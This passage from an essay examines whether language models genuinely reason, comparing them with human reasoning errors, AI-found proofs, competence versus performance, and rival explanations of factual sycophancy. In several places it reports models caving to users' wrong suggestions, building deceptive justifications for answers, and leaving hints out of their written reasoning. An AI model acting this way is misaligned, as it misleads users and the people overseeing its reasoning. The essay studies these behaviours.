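Most students (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the risky gain and the sure loss, which give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. This pair is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 other students the combined options with the addition already done, all 86 chose the better one. The original result was similar in a scaled-down version with real money, where 6% chose the better pair.

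If nothing but reasons could change a reasoner's answers, these students would not count as reasoners. A defender could weaken the premise to say that reasons do not fully determine an answer if something else changes it. This is more plausible, but it applies only to the answers that changed, so it no longer supports a conclusion about models' reasoning in general. Even the changed answers depended partly on how firmly the model held its original answer.

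### Pattern matching in people and models

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios and asked which of two endings was more likely. People chose correctly 71% of the time on average, and models tended to make mistakes on the same questions as people.

In one scenario, coffee is on a table and someone turns on the stove. Asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder, 79% of people correctly chose colder. When the researchers replaced the coffee with stew, fewer than 1% chose colder. Inattention does not fully explain such mistakes, because in a second group of 70 people, getting a question wrong once raised the odds of getting it wrong again almost fourfold.

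The researchers also examined attention heads, the parts of a model that each compute one of its attention averages. Some heads responded mainly to details that should not matter, such as whether a painting or a mountain was north of someone. Others responded to the relation that mattered, such as north or south. Switching off the heads that responded to irrelevant details made the models' answers much less like people's, while switching off the others had less effect.

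Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. They accept that surface content shapes a model's answers, but they reject the inference that relying on pattern matching makes reasoning shallow, because by that standard people would not really reason either.

Some of the human mistakes may be less serious than they look. A result below 1% is far worse than guessing, so people must have had a reason to choose "warmer". When a story mentions turning on a stove, someone is usually about to heat the food, and readers may have assumed that step. The comparison also fits the best models less well, since DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, partly by avoiding mistakes that people often made.

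### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence against step 3. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each letter satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "A or B or not C". With *n* letters there are 2ⁿ combinations to try, and the hypothesis was that even the best method would need time that grows exponentially with *n*. "The Exponential Time Refutation", by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (October 2026), reports that OpenAI's refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic's "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026) reports that a Claude model found the core of the method without human input.

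These results are hard to explain as repetition of familiar text. Many published results relied on the hypothesis, so a model that followed most of its training text would probably have accepted it. Floridi and colleagues, writing before these refutations, suggest that models sometimes outperform people because they have absorbed many similar examples, like a student who has studied solved problems. That may explain good exam results, but it is a much less plausible explanation for a discovery that contradicted what researchers had assumed.

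One reply is that a proof checker filters out the failures. If a model produced a valid proof only once in 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

Readers would then see a perfect proof from a process that fails 99.9% of the time. So a checked proof is poor evidence of how reliable a model is.

But the checker can only accept or reject a proof, which doesn't account for how the model found one. If a proof needed 200 steps and the model picked each one blindly from ten possibilities, it would find that proof about once in 10²⁰⁰ attempts. To succeed in a realistic number of attempts, the model must be far better than chance at choosing steps that lead to a solution, even on a problem nobody has solved, and that is strong evidence of reasoning.

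Floridi and colleagues regard a model's need for outside checks as confirmation that it cannot verify its own output. However, Studdiford and Lupyan point out that people also rely on outside help, including diagrams and calculations on paper, for formal problems.

A better reply is that proofs and reports settle different kinds of question. Nobody can deduce where Franz Ferdinand was assassinated, so a model has to rely on what people have written. Whether a proof is valid depends on its steps, not on how many people deny the theorem. A model could therefore be excellent at mathematics and still give ten copies of a news report too much weight. Naphade likewise warns that models may combine evidence differently in mathematics and formal logic.

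This distinction limits what the proofs show, but it does not neatly divide models' behaviour. GPT-5 produced "proofs" of false statements even when it had solved the true versions, and *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* found similar failures in GPT-5.2. Weighing reports can also become a calculation if the prompt states how accurate the reports are and how closely they are related. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exact answers to Shao and colleagues' problems of this kind.

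### Written reasoning as a facade

Finding unfaithful reasoning in some cases does not establish step 4. Models often leave a hint out of their written reasoning, but an explanation can omit one influence and still describe others correctly. The written reasoning can also affect the answer. In the experiment by Feng and colleagues, writing out their reasoning made five of six models less likely to give up a correct answer for a user's suggestion.

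Floridi and colleagues argue that a prompt such as "let's think step by step" makes a model imitate the way people write out solutions. Even if this is right, the model then predicts its answer from a context that includes those steps, so the imitation can affect the answer.

A model can also be steered by added text and identify that text in its explanation. When the unmodified Qwen3-8B went along with false facts in its prompt, it usually cited the prompt as its source.

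### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what someone knows or is able to do, from performance, what they actually do when tested. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machines, mainly image-recognition systems. Babies are an example of the distinction in humans. They drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in puppet shows they stare longer at objects that float without support than at objects resting on a surface. They expect things to fall, but their poor control of their hands had hidden this.

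Such tests can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees might fail to learn English only because they can't pronounce it, so researchers tried to teach a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar, which suggests that pronunciation was not the main obstacle. Firestone gives a similar example from machines. Nine image-recognition networks learned to tell whether two shapes touched but did little better than chance at telling whether they were the same. Differences in how people and machines take the test did not seem to explain this failure.

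In these terms, one-sided text in the context might be an obstacle to performance that a new conversation removes. The Llama model that had wavered over Belgrade answered "Sarajevo" again once the argument was gone, so it seems to have had the competence all along.

But a lookup table, which cannot reason, could pass the same test. It could pair the question alone with the right answer, "Sarajevo", and the question plus four insistent messages with "Belgrade". Deleting the messages would then bring back the right answer. Getting the right answer in a new conversation shows only that the model can still produce it, which is unsurprising because its weights have not changed.

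Leaving the misleading text in place and changing how the question is asked is more informative. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to check the statistics in Pradhan and Goley's group chats led it to discount mainly the impossible ones, which it could already identify when reviewing a claim by itself. Similarly, Tversky and Kahneman's students chose the better pair once someone had combined the options for them. The Opus 4.5 result is good evidence that the model is sensitive to framing, but some of the other models became wary of valid and impossible statistics alike.

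Floridi and colleagues cite a related result as evidence for the shallow view. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now outdated, often accepted fallacious arguments unless the prompt asked for criticism. If asking for criticism was enough for the models to identify the fallacies, they already had at least some ability to do so but were not using it.

Testing a model on new problems can also rule out a lookup table as the explanation for its answers. Suppose a prompt contains six reports, each for or against a claim, and each with one of 50 stated levels of accuracy. That allows 2⁶ × 50⁶, or a trillion, different prompts, without counting the ways the reports could be related. A model that reliably answers prompts drawn at random from this set must be calculating in some way. Even if it uses a formula it learned in training, applying that formula correctly to new evidence is a form of reasoning.

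The distinction is easy to misuse, because one could blame every wrong answer on performance and credit every right one to competence. To prevent this, researchers should say beforehand which change should reveal the ability. If that change does not help, as sign language did not help Nim, they should count the failure as evidence that the ability is missing.

### What the rival views predict

Naphade defends one form of the shallow view, and Floridi and colleagues defend another. In both, a model's answer follows from patterns in the text and does not depend on how well the evidence supports it. Shapira and colleagues defend what could be called the bad-weighting view. They describe factual sycophancy as "a lapse in epistemic vigilance", in which a model uses a claim as evidence but gives it too much weight.

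On the compliance view, a model gives the answer the user or the prompt seems to want, while its own estimate may stay the same. Yao and colleagues interpret the effect of bare objections this way, and Feng and colleagues come close when they describe models constructing deceptive justifications for a suggested answer. Both studies are about people's opinions, so neither group defends this explanation for large sets of documents.

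The table compares the simplest form of each view.

| Test | Shallow view | Bad-weighting view | Compliance view | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a source's stated accuracy | Little change | More influence | Little change | More influence (Shapira and colleagues) |
| Have the user and a credible source suggest different wrong answers | No consistent preference | The source has more influence | The user has more influence | The source usually had more influence (Shapira and colleagues) |
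| Show the answer only to a private grader | No change | No change | The user has less influence | Almost no change (Shapira and colleagues) |
| Object without giving a reason | Depends on wording | Firm answers hold better | Firm answers give way too | Firm and loose answers gave way about equally in most chat models (Yao and colleagues) |
| Repeat an option that does not exist | Many answers change | Few answers change | No clear prediction | 15% of correct answers became wrong (Hu and Qu) |
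| Replace paraphrases with independent documents | Little change | More influence | Little change | Mixed (Naphade; *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*) |
| Tell the model to use its own knowledge | Little change | Some change | The original answer returns | Wrong answers fell from 98% to 6% in GPT-5.5, but only from 96% to 71% in DeepSeek V3 (Jeripity Venkata) |

The results on source accuracy and on conflicts between sources and users are the best evidence for bad weighting. The private-grader test is less useful for telling the views apart, because under the instructions in both conditions, only correct answers earned a reward. Yao and colleagues' result supports the compliance explanation, at least for cases where a user objects without giving a reason.

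A more sophisticated version of the shallow view could account for many of these results. For example, a model might have learned to follow answers that appear near phrases like "correct on 90% of previous questions." But as the shallow view includes more cues, and allows that the model combines them more appropriately, it differs less from the view that the model is weighing evidence. The two views still differ on whether the model can handle unfamiliar combinations of evidence, which problems with newly chosen numbers test.

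The same model can also both weigh evidence and comply with instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol could combine the independent reports in Shao and colleagues' study almost perfectly, yet they obeyed an instruction to count each source only once, which made their answers worse.
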